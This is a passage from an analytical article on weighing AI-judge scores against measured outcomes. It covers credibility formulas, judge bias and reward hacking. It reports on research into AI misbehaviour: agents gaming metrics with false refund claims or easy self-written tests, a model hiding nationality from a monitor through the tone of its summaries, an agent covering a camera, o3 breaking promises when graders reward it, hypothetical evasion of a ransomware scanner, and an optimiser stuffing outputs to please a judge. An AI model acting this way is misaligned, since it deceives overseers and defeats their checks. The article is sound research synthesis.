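The same attempts can be used to measure all eight blocks, because the random choices are independent. Small effects are still hard to detect. With the support agent's outcome variance of 0.2275, 300 attempts give a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, and a standard error of one point would require 9,100 attempts. Pham and colleagues measured blocks instead of single lessons because a single lesson rarely changes success enough to detect.

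They kept the blocks with positive effects, up to 40% of the playbook's length. For the full method, they shortened three playbooks this way. They then tested the shortened playbooks, the whole ones and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and used whichever scored best. The table gives average scores over 19 combinations of system, model and task.

| What the agent read | Average success |
|---|---|
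| No playbook | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own judgement | 53.8 |
| Blocks chosen by measured effect, one playbook | 61.6 |
| Best whole playbook or none, chosen by measured success | 66.4 |
| Full method | 66.9 |

The gap between 66.9 and 53.8 overstates the value of measuring individual blocks, because the full method also picks the best of several playbooks. The fair comparison, for single playbooks cut to the same length, is 61.6 with 53.8. Testing whole playbooks and using the best one, or none, did nearly as well as the full method. Both comparisons still favour measurement over the system's own judgement.

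Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between ACE's "helpful" tags and the measured effects was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Noise in the measured effects lowers this figure, so the tags may be somewhat better than it suggests. But the blocks that did the most harm had more "helpful" tags than any others except the blocks that helped most.

This was a hard test for judgement, because deciding whether a lesson will improve future work is harder than deciding whether one conversation solved a customer's problem. Unlike an AI judge with no access to outcomes, ACE's reviewing step also received some feedback about results, such as whether a task had passed. The reviewing step failed because it had nothing to compare those results with. A company that follows outcomes without randomising could make the same mistake.

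The support company could run this experiment on live conversations. With 600 outcomes a month, it would measure each block's effect with a standard error of about four points, which is enough to detect a block that lowers results by 15 points. But half of the customers would deal with an agent that had read the harmful block, whereas failures in a simulation would not affect customers.

### The argument against rewarding results

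Suppose the company counts a problem as solved if the customer doesn't get in touch again within a week, and trains its agent on that measure. The agent could raise its score by telling customers that refunds take ten days. Fewer would call back within the week, so the company would record more solved problems even though no more refunds had arrived. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it.

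Process supervision tries to prevent this by scoring the steps of the work instead of only the result. An overseer reading the message about refunds could mark it as false without waiting a week. Reviewing actions before they take effect also matters when a harm is irreversible. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's account in one conversation in 1,000, about ten of the company's customers lose their accounts each month. There is a 55% chance that none of them is among the 600 whose outcomes the company learns.

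But scoring the steps isn't enough if training also rewards each step for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, propose to cut that link. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step $i$ that leads to the highest expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", sets $\gamma$ to zero and adds an approval score $A_i$:

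$$r_i + A_i.$$

The approval score is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. It can come from a person, a trained model or even a prediction market, but it must not depend on what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer understands how each step helps.

Under ordinary training, a week without a call reinforces the false message about refunds. Under MONA, the message's only reward is the score the overseer gives it at the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive from training to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer in the current step. If the overseer doesn't know how long refunds take, the false message could still earn approval, because MONA doesn't protect against tricks that work in a single step.

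### Tests with code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings they had designed to encourage an agent to cheat over several steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. The MONA version earned a lower training reward, but its code did better on the hidden tests.

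In the second setting, loan decisions, the model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a small loan in neutral terms for a Welsh teacher, but stressed how little income was left for an otherwise identical English teacher. The MONA version reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected its decisions.

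Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the results stayed much the same. This suggests that the monitor had not taught the model to hide its reasoning. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then collected the reward twice, but a MONA agent didn't. Adding noise to the approval scores meant the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the cheat.

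In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tested replacing the overseer's approval with an outcome. They had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scored its decision. The agent again hid nationality in the tone of the summary, and the fixed copy responded to it. Feeding outcomes into the judge's scores can therefore bring back the behaviour that MONA is meant to prevent. The approval in this test came entirely from outcomes, so it is unclear whether blending in a small share of outcomes would have the same effect.

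The experiments used a model that is now old, on tasks with only two steps. They show that this kind of cheating can happen and that a short horizon can stop it, but not how common such cheating would be in a support agent.

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In the loan task, the lost reward was exactly the gain from discriminating by nationality. In other cases, MONA would miss a good strategy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which experts at first thought was a blunder. A MONA agent would probably never learn that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Silver and Sutton object to this limit, while Farquhar and colleagues accept it in exchange for safety. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and preferred better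 monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025.

### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Training on graded results may also change what a model aims at. If a grader rewards good work, a model that tries to do good work will behave the same way as one that tries to get high grades, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then measured the difference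 in how often the two copies used that style. Merely reading about a style could make a model use it more, but both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel out.

The researchers also used the method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

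| Stage of o3 training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users or developers. Their preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the training made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

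A trait can spread in training without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, by which a trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany success, whether or not it causes it. In a simple simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action, a separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. Reasoning about the grader could spread in the same way if such reasoning tends to produce answers that score well.

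*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because pleasing the grader scores well across many tasks.

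The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found no such effect.

The o3 result also doesn't compare outcomes with judges, because Højmark and colleagues count any automated process that scores a model's output as a grader, including an AI judge that supplies rewards. Replacing outcomes with a judge's approval might only change which grader the model tries to satisfy. The result does weaken one argument for outcomes, that an accurate measure is a safe one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by the same researchers, points out that a model trained with a perfect grader could still misbehave where it isn't being graded.

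### How each side answers the other

Silver and Sutton propose to counter reward hacking by continually adjusting the reward. A neural network would combine signals from the world according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would then correct the combination when it produces unwelcome results. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and change them when someone games the system, and they admit that it guarantees nothing. Judgement still has a large role in this proposal, since the user's satisfaction is the top-level objective and the measured signals are a means to it.

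Supporters of outcomes can also point out that a model in training can learn to fool its overseer, for example by confidently claiming success.

The other side mainly replies that people can adjust a reward only after noticing something is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that an agent trained to make a profit starts sending out ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware at first. If the developers then penalised the agent whenever the scanner raised an alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

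The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile than the two positions. In the playbook study, the benchmark's own checks determined whether a task had succeeded, and the researchers used the results to choose lessons and playbooks, not to retrain the model. In the coding experiment, the agent wrote the tests that set its reward, and training pushed it towards whatever passed them. Outcomes deserve more trust when the system can't influence how they are measured, and less when it has had many chances to learn to influence the measurement.

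### If measured outcomes are biased too

The credibility formula assumes that outcomes are right on average. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is true. Let $c$ be the outcome bias, the average error of the outcome measure in one direction. The average of $n$ outcomes is then

$$\bar{X} = p + c + e,$$

where $p$ is the true success rate and $e$ is chance error. With a judge whose bias is $b$, the expected value of the blended estimate is

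$$Z(p+c) + (1-Z)(p+b) = p + \frac{nc + Kb}{n+K}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $p + c$. More outcomes remove the judge's bias and put the outcome bias in its place.

Suppose again that the company counts a problem as solved when the customer doesn't call back within a week. Some customers have given up, so the measured rate is 75% when the true rate is 65%, which makes $c = 0.10$. The table shows the average estimate with the lenient judge, which predicts 80%, and with a better judge, which predicts 70%.

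| Known outcomes | Lenient judge (K ≈ 10) | Better judge (K = 91) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| 10,000 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

With the better judge, every additional outcome makes the estimate worse on average. The company's software records callbacks for every conversation, so the company can have 10,000 of these outcomes after one month. The standard error is then 0.4 points, so the company is very confident in a figure that is ten points too high. Measures that are easy enough to collect for every case, like callbacks, are often only indirect evidence of what the company wants to know.

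Decay schedules and correction are also subject to the outcome bias. A decay schedule ends at $p + c$ when the judge's weight reaches zero. Correction uses outcomes to measure the judge's error, so its estimate is centred on $p + c$ from the start. Only a company that keeps the judge in charge avoids the outcome bias, and its estimate stays at $p + b$. For estimating a success rate, the choice between following outcomes at once and keeping the judge in charge therefore depends on which bias is larger.

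If the company knows roughly how large both errors tend to be, and they are unrelated, it can add $c^2$ to the variance of the outcomes. The best weight on outcomes then never exceeds

$$\frac{b^2+\tau^2}{b^2+\tau^2+c^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the judge spread. With a typical outcome error of 0.10, the limit is 69% for a judge that is typically wrong by 0.15, and 20% for one that is typically wrong by 0.05. Here, though, both sources are too high, perhaps because the agent's confident manner misleads the judge and also persuades customers to stop calling. No weight between 0 and 1 can bring the estimate down to 65%.

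The company can't detect this by comparing its two sources, because the comparison gives only $b - c$. The lenient judge predicts 80% and the measured rate is 75%, so the judge appears to be off by five points when it is off by 15. Because the outcomes share most of the judge's error, the company would set $K$ at 75 instead of 10 and trust the judge more.

Even a sound check on practice tasks can give a biased estimate of performance on the tasks that matter. In the playbook study, the practice tasks for the app benchmark differed from the final ones. For one model, the full method chose a Dynamic Cheatsheet playbook that scored 63.5 on the final tasks, compared with 70.6 without a playbook. Pham and colleagues attribute such failures largely to this difference between tasks, which more practice on the same kind of task would not remove.

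To find $c$, the company needs a third source that it trusts more, such as staff who check whether the refund arrived. It can then treat the callback measure as another judge and correct it with the methods of the previous section. If the measure's only errors are the 10% of conversations in which customers gave up, 100 random audits would estimate $c$ with a standard error of three percentage points.

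But an audit done before training may not hold afterwards. In the coding experiment, ordinary training drove up the measured reward while the code did badly on the hidden tests, so training itself produced the outcome bias. A company that trains its agent on callbacks would have to repeat the audit after each round. It should also keep the audit results out of the reward, so that training doesn't teach the agent to satisfy the auditors as well.

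## Whether the judge's reliability can be estimated

The credibility constant is $K = \sigma^2/(b^2+\tau^2)$, where $b^2+\tau^2$ is the judge's average squared error across groups of tasks. A company can't observe that error directly because it never learns any group's true success rate. It has only the judge's prediction and a noisy average of outcomes.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes, group by group

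Suppose the support company sorts its conversations into $G$ groups, such as billing questions and password resets, and has $n$ outcomes in each. The gap between the judge's prediction and the average outcome in group $j$ is

$$D_j = J_j - \bar{X}_j = b + u_j - e_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the judge's departure from its usual bias and $e_j$ is chance error in the outcomes. The squared gap has an expected value of

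$$b^2+\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The last term reflects luck in the outcomes, so the company subtracts it. Its estimate of the judge's squared error is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_j D_j^2 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{n},$$

with $\hat{\sigma}^2$ taken from the variation of outcomes inside the groups.

With 20 groups of 30 outcomes, the mean squared gap might be 0.030. Noise in the outcomes accounts for $0.2275/30 = 0.0076$ of this, which leaves 0.0224 for the judge's error. The judge's typical error is therefore 0.15, and $K = 0.2275/0.0224$, or about 10. Without the subtraction, the company would attribute chance variation in the outcomes to the judge and get a $K$ of 7.6.

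If the judge's errors vary from group to group along a normal curve, with little shared bias, the standard error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{G}}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

Here it is 0.0095, so $K$ could easily be anywhere from 7 to 18. For a group with 30 outcomes, using $K = 18$ instead of $K = 10$ raises the typical error of the blend only from 0.075 to 0.078.

### What goes wrong with three outcomes per group

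With only three outcomes in each of the 20 groups, the noise term is 0.076, more than three times the judge's squared error of 0.0225, which the company is trying to estimate. The standard error is about 0.03, also larger than the judge's squared error. About one time in four, the noise term exceeds the mean squared gap, so the estimate is negative.

An estimate of a squared error can be negative even though the true value can't be, and even when no one has made a mistake. SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, lists variability in the data as one cause of negative estimates, even when the true value is positive. A better formula doesn't easily avoid the problem. *Parameter Estimation in Credibility Theory* shows that, in models that estimate several such quantities together, no estimator in a large class of unbiased ones always gives an admissible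 answer.

Replacing a negative estimate with zero is the usual remedy, but it is a bad choice here. If the judge's error is set to zero, $K$ is infinite and outcomes get no weight, however many arrive later. The lenient judge's 80% would stand unchanged after 1,000 outcomes averaging 65%. *Improving the EBLUPs of balanced mixed-effects models* (Weerahandi and Ananda, 2015) describes the same problem in marketing and clinical research, where a zero estimate makes the predictions for all groups practically equal. An insurer would charge every client the average rate, and the support company would use the judge's prediction for every group when it had the least evidence that the judge was any good.

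Official statisticians, who often have thin survey samples for small areas, have alternatives. *Comparison of some positive variance estimators for the Fay-Herriot small area model*, from Statistics Canada, describes a procedure that keeps the usual estimate when it is positive and otherwise uses a method that always gives a positive one. In the article's simulations, estimators that are positive by design varied less but tended to be too high. For a company weighing a judge, erring high is safer because overestimating the judge's error lowers $K$ and so gives outcomes more weight.

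### The actuaries' estimator and its trap

Actuaries already have a standard estimator for the Bühlmann–Straub model. Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, a study note for actuarial exams, covers it and proves it unbiased. Applied to the judge's gaps, with $n_j$ outcomes in group $j$ and $N$ in total, it is

$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j(D_j-\bar{D})^2-(G-1)\hat{\sigma}^2}{N-\sum_j n_j^2/N}.$$

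The formula for $\hat{\tau}^2$ leaves out a judge's bias because it subtracts $\bar{D}$, the average gap over all groups. This subtraction suits an insurer, which measures how far clients lie from their own average, but a judge's average gap is its bias. If a judge is 0.15 too generous in every group, $\hat{\tau}^2$ comes out at about zero, and a company that put this value into the credibility formula would trust the judge completely.

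The company can avoid this by measuring the gaps from zero:

$$\frac{\sum_j n_jD_j^2-G\hat{\sigma}^2}{N}.$$

It can instead subtract $\bar{D}$ from the judge's predictions, the kind of correction described earlier, and then use $\hat{\tau}^2$ for the remaining error. With 600 outcomes and an error that is all bias, $\bar{D}$ has a standard error of 0.02, so this usually works well.

Dean adds in a footnote that the credibility estimate is optimal only with the true variances. Actuaries commonly use estimates instead, and the resulting errors can be large. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* applied the Bühlmann–Straub model to ten years of commercial car insurance results from 96 American insurers. For small accounts, the slope relating actual results to predictions was about 4 when it should have been 1, so real differences between accounts were about four times as large as predicted.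 Large accounts, which differed from small ones, dominated the benchmark. A company that estimates $K$ mostly from its busiest product lines could make the same error for its small groups, where $K$ matters most. The standard method also gives no margin of error for the weight.

### A prior on K

A Bayesian model treats the judge's error as uncertain and starts with a prior for it. *Skewed Score*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, does this for graders. Each grader has its own leniency, drawn from a distribution for its type, human or AI. The model estimates the average and spread of each type, and uses other graders' scores to help estimate the leniency of graders with few scores. The prior for the spread is a half-Cauchy, which allows values near zero but leaves a good chance of large ones. In *LLM judges on trial*, a plain-language account, the institute says it chose a Bayesian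 approach to avoid overcommitting to single values when data are noisy or scarce.

The difference is easiest to see in the worst case, when 20 groups of three outcomes give an estimate of exactly zero. If the company starts by treating every value of the judge's typical error as equally likely, and errors follow a normal curve, the average squared error after seeing the data is still about 0.019. That gives a $K$ of 12, whereas the zero estimate makes $K$ infinite. The data are consistent with a perfect judge but also with a fairly poor one, and the average reflects both possibilities.

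With so little evidence, much of that 12 comes from the prior. A company that started out confident in its judge would get a higher figure. The prior is still a guess, but its influence shrinks gradually as outcomes arrive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* derives Bühlmann–Straub as a limiting case of such a model, so a company can use a prior without abandoning the actuarial formula.

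### Asking the judge again

It would be convenient if a company could learn the judge's reliability from its scores alone, without paying for outcomes.

Repeated scoring is the simplest attempt. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, a study from Tencent and several universities, had a judge apply each criterion in a scoring guide five times to the same answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge passes a given answer. The variance of its verdicts splits into two parts:

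$$\mathrm{Var}(q)+E[q(1-q)].$$

The left-hand term measures stable differences between answers, and the right-hand term measures the judge's inconsistency about the same answer. With one verdict per answer, only the sum is visible. Two or more verdicts make it possible to separate the terms. If $\phi$ is the stable share of the variance in a single verdict, the stable share in an average of $m$ verdicts is

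$$\frac{m\phi}{1+(m-1)\phi}.$$

With $\phi = 0.3$, five verdicts raise it from 30% to 68%.

A judge's inconsistency is a sign of error, and filtering it out improved training. On medical conversations, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Yin and colleagues dropped criteria whose apparent differences between answers were probably noise, and the trained models scored 3.1 and 3.7 points higher on average than models trained on all the criteria. In a sample of 100 training cases per benchmark, the filtered signal also agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time, a gain of at least 11% with every judge tested.

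A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. Yin and colleagues also made the judge more consistent by having it always choose its most probable next word, and its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when the same judge reasoned at length. A judge that passed every conversation with a confident closing message, whether or not the conversation succeeded, would look ideal in the variance split, because its verdicts would differ between conversations and never change on repetition.

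### Asking other judges

A company might instead compare its judge with a panel of others, which works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each set had 1,000 questions, each with 100 human answers. When their answers were scored as right or wrong, the 32 judges together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

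The arithmetic behind such figures is simple if every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$. Then $k$ judges are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two effective votes from 32 judges imply a correlation of 0.48, and at that correlation an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.1.

Li and colleagues also asked how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion on each question. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, and by extrapolation a panel of any size would do no better than about four. Small panels became more accurate and more diverse when the researchers replaced one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes, though finding those replacements required human labels.

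If the company used another judge in place of outcomes, it would miss the error the two judges share. For two judges with the same squared error, half the average squared gap between them equals that squared error times $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.48, the company would detect about half of its judge's squared error and set $K$ almost twice as high as it should be. The correlation may well be higher for group averages, since averaging removes the noise that differs between judges and leaves the leniency they share.

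A human reference based on too few answers can also make judges' errors look more alike than they are. When Li and colleagues used five human answers per question instead of 100, one measure of the panel's effective size fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on the first set and from about 6.5 to 4.3 on the others. Chance error in the reference shifts every judge's apparent error in the same direction, so it looks like a mistake they all share. Outcome noise has the same effect if a company doesn't subtract it before estimating $K$.

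Panels can still help identify which verdicts to recheck. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) builds a risk score without using correct answers. The score combines three signs: uncertainty in the panel, judges whose confidence doesn't fit the others' verdicts, and verdicts that change when the answers are swapped or the instructions change. On a general-knowledge test, the panel's majority was wrong on 23% of questions overall, but on only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. For votes between chatbot answers, the figures were 34% and 20%.

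A company could use this ranking to decide which conversations its staff should check. But it needs correct answers to tell whether 6% or 20% of the "safe" half is wrong, because the model behind the score estimates the panel's consensus rather than the truth. Ba and colleagues point out that their uncertainty measure stays low when judges confidently agree on something false.

### Why scores alone can't reveal the bias

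These failures have a mathematical cause. A judge score is $p + b + e_i$, so raising $b$ by 0.10 and lowering $p$ by 0.10 leaves every score unchanged. An agent that solves 75% of problems under a judge with a bias of 0.05 gets the same average score as one that solves 65% under a judge with a bias of 0.15.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a less obvious version for judges that compare two answers. Developers often try to remove a preference for long answers by adding length to the statistical model. The log-odds that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $c$ are then

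$$\theta_a-\theta_c+\beta(x_a-x_c)+\kappa,$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ records whether it is elaborate or terse, $\beta$ is the judge's taste for elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from $\beta$, and all the predicted probabilities stay the same. The comparisons can't show whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge likes elaboration.

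More data doesn't help estimate $\beta$. In 48 sets of real judge verdicts, Xu and colleagues changed $\beta$ and refitted the other parameters, and the fit was identical to four decimal places. It was still identical with 26 times as many comparisons. Standard software still reports a value for $\beta$, but that value is determined by the prior, which in effect assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. Tuning the prior on the same verdicts, a common way to avoid choosing it by hand, only replaces this assumption with another.

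Sometimes the assumption is right. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers for which they had made length irrelevant to quality, and measured what share of the five best answers the ranking found. The correction raised that share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap but competent judges. The strongest judges already found all five answers without it. On real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%. In simulations, it became harmful once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

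The data do determine $\beta$ if the judge compares a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so a consistent preference must come from presentation or position, and swapping the order measures the judge's preference for the first answer. More comparisons make the estimate of $\beta$ more precise. The support company could similarly rewrite a conversation's closing message in a confident and a modest tone, without changing what the agent did, to learn how much tone affects the score. This would measure only part of $b$, because it would miss leniency that applies to both versions.

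The other option is to use a small set of trusted answers. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with these answers at least as well as the raw ranking did. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trials. But the trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6% of sets. The rule also missed many cases where the correction would have helped, applying it in 34% of them with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

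Trusted answers also make it possible to separate bias from noise. In a simulated example in *Skewed Score*, human and AI graders scored the same answers, and a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which looks like noise. Agreement rose substantially after the model removed each grader's general leniency or severity, so most of the disagreement was a consistent shift in scores. The framework treats the human scores as the reference. Without that reference, it could show that the two kinds of grader differ, but not which is wrong.

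A company can also predict reliability case by case. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model for each combination of judge, task and quality being scored to predict whether the judge's score will be close to an expert's. This again requires expert scores for every combination.

### A field test against sales

Most checks of AI judges compare their scores with human opinion. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores with whether customers paid. It used conversations from a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell a service to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations with human consultants on seven qualities, each from 1 to 5. The parent had paid in 25 of them.

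| Quality scored by the judge | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to press and when to pause) | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Product accuracy | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier messages | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the top two qualities remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven. Among conversations of equal length, each additional point for pacing was associated with 3.2 times the odds of a sale (95% interval 1.4 to 7.2). The total score predicted sales less well than either of the top two alone because it also counted qualities that had little to do with buying. Raising the weight of pacing to 40% and dropping memory increased the total's correlation with sales to 0.35.

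Chen and colleagues had chosen those weights from a pilot of 14 conversations, so the 60 were a partly independent test. They then refitted the weights four times, each time on 45 of the 60 conversations, and tested them on the other 15. The average correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.18 for equal weights, but the results varied so much between the four test sets that the improvement could be due to chance.

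The pilot shows the risk of judging reliability from a small sample. Conversations without a sale scored higher than those with one, 2.70 against 2.48, which suggested that the judge's scores were misleading. But the pilot mixed human consultants, who made all three sales, with an AI agent, which made none but earned high marks for memory. In the larger, human-only sample, successful conversations scored higher.

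Even 60 outcomes leave the judge's value very uncertain. The 95% interval for the pacing correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.56, so in the correction described earlier, such scores could replace anywhere from 1% to 31% of a company's outcomes. Sales were also far more common in the sample than in normal business, where only 319 of 59,316 conversations, about 0.5%, led to a verified sale. If pacing scores differed by the same amount between conversations with and without a sale across all of these, the correlation would be about 0.06, and the scores would replace almost none of the outcomes needed to estimate the overall sales rate.

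Willing buyers may also make a consultant's pacing look good, so improving the score might not produce more sales. The judge scored the same conversations in which parents decided whether to buy, so it may have picked up signs of the result. A sale also isn't the same as a good result for the customer. Of the successful conversations that the researchers examined closely, 43% mentioned a refund. Chen and colleagues recommend that a repeat study use at least 200 conversations, including some with AI agents.

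The study doesn't provide a $K$ either. A score of 2.8 out of 5 isn't a predicted sales rate, so there is no prediction error to square. The company would have to use one set of outcomes to convert scores into predictions, then measure the error on another set. Correction doesn't need these steps. In simulations by Sargent and colleagues, a weight tuned on the data approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.

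### When an estimate beats a guess

*An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (1986) found that results are "relatively insensitive to misestimates of k". The error formula for the blend shows how insensitive. If a company's $K$ is wrong by a factor $f$, in either direction, its average squared error exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\frac{(f-1)^2}{4f}.$$

Doubling or halving $K$ therefore adds at most 6% to the typical error. Changing it by a factor of four adds at most 25%, and changing it by a factor of nine adds at most 67%. $K$ differs by a factor of nine between a judge wrong by 0.05 and one wrong by 0.15.

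An estimate from data has to do better than that. The table below assumes 20 groups, a true $K$ of 10, and judge errors that are normally distributed across groups. The company sets negative estimates to zero and applies the result to a new group with ten outcomes.

| Outcomes per group | Total | Chance of a zero or negative estimate | As good as a guess wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
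| 5 | 100 | 14% | 3 |
| 10 | 200 | 3% | 2 |
| 30 | 600 | under 0.1% | 1.6 |

The company needs a little more than $K$ outcomes in each of 20 groups to beat a guess that is wrong by a factor of two. For the lenient judge, that is just over 200 outcomes in total, or less than two weeks' worth. For a better judge, with a $K$ of 91, the company needs about 1,800, or three months' worth, because the judge's small errors are harder to distinguish from luck.

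With only four product lines, the standard error of the judge's spread is at least 71% of the spread itself, however many outcomes each line has. A new version has too few outcomes to estimate its own $K$, so the company has to use one estimated from older versions.

Until then the company has to guess $K$. The 1986 note gives a rule of thumb that the number of claims an insurer requires for full credibility is about eight times $K$. The support agent's standard of 583 outcomes would imply a $K$ of 73, which suits a judge that is typically wrong by 0.056. That gives an untested judge too much weight. A typical error of 0.10 gives a $K$ of 23, which is within a factor of four of the right value for any judge whose typical error is between 0.05 and 0.20. The company can use that guess as the centre of a prior, so that it never has to choose a day to switch to the estimate.

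## Whether the judge's errors stay the same over time

An estimate of $K$ describes the errors a judge has already made. A company that uses it to blend next month's scores with next month's outcomes assumes that the errors will stay about the same size. They may not, because training can teach an agent to exploit the judge, and the judge can become less or more accurate. The agent's true success rate can also change, which makes old outcomes a poor guide to the present even if the judge stays the same.

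### Training against a fixed judge

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the work it scores changes. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes production systems in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. One of the judges compared an agent's explanations of faulty contract clauses with those of human reviewers. The optimiser had the agent open every explanation with stock phrases full of the terms this judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. The test sets of this type had fewer than 20 cases each, so the figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

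Wahi tried over six rounds to improve a different judge, which rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. With the original instructions, the judge matched the reference score for 25 of them. Wahi then rewrote the instructions four times, adding stricter definitions and automatic caps for known defects, and the judge still matched only 23 to 25. In the last round, the judge had to write its explanation before its score, and it matched 28, only three more than at the start. A model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Wahi did not test in any round whether the judge had become harder to exploit.

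Tuning a judge automatically also has risks. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The system still selected the placeholder because the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The error fell because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s.

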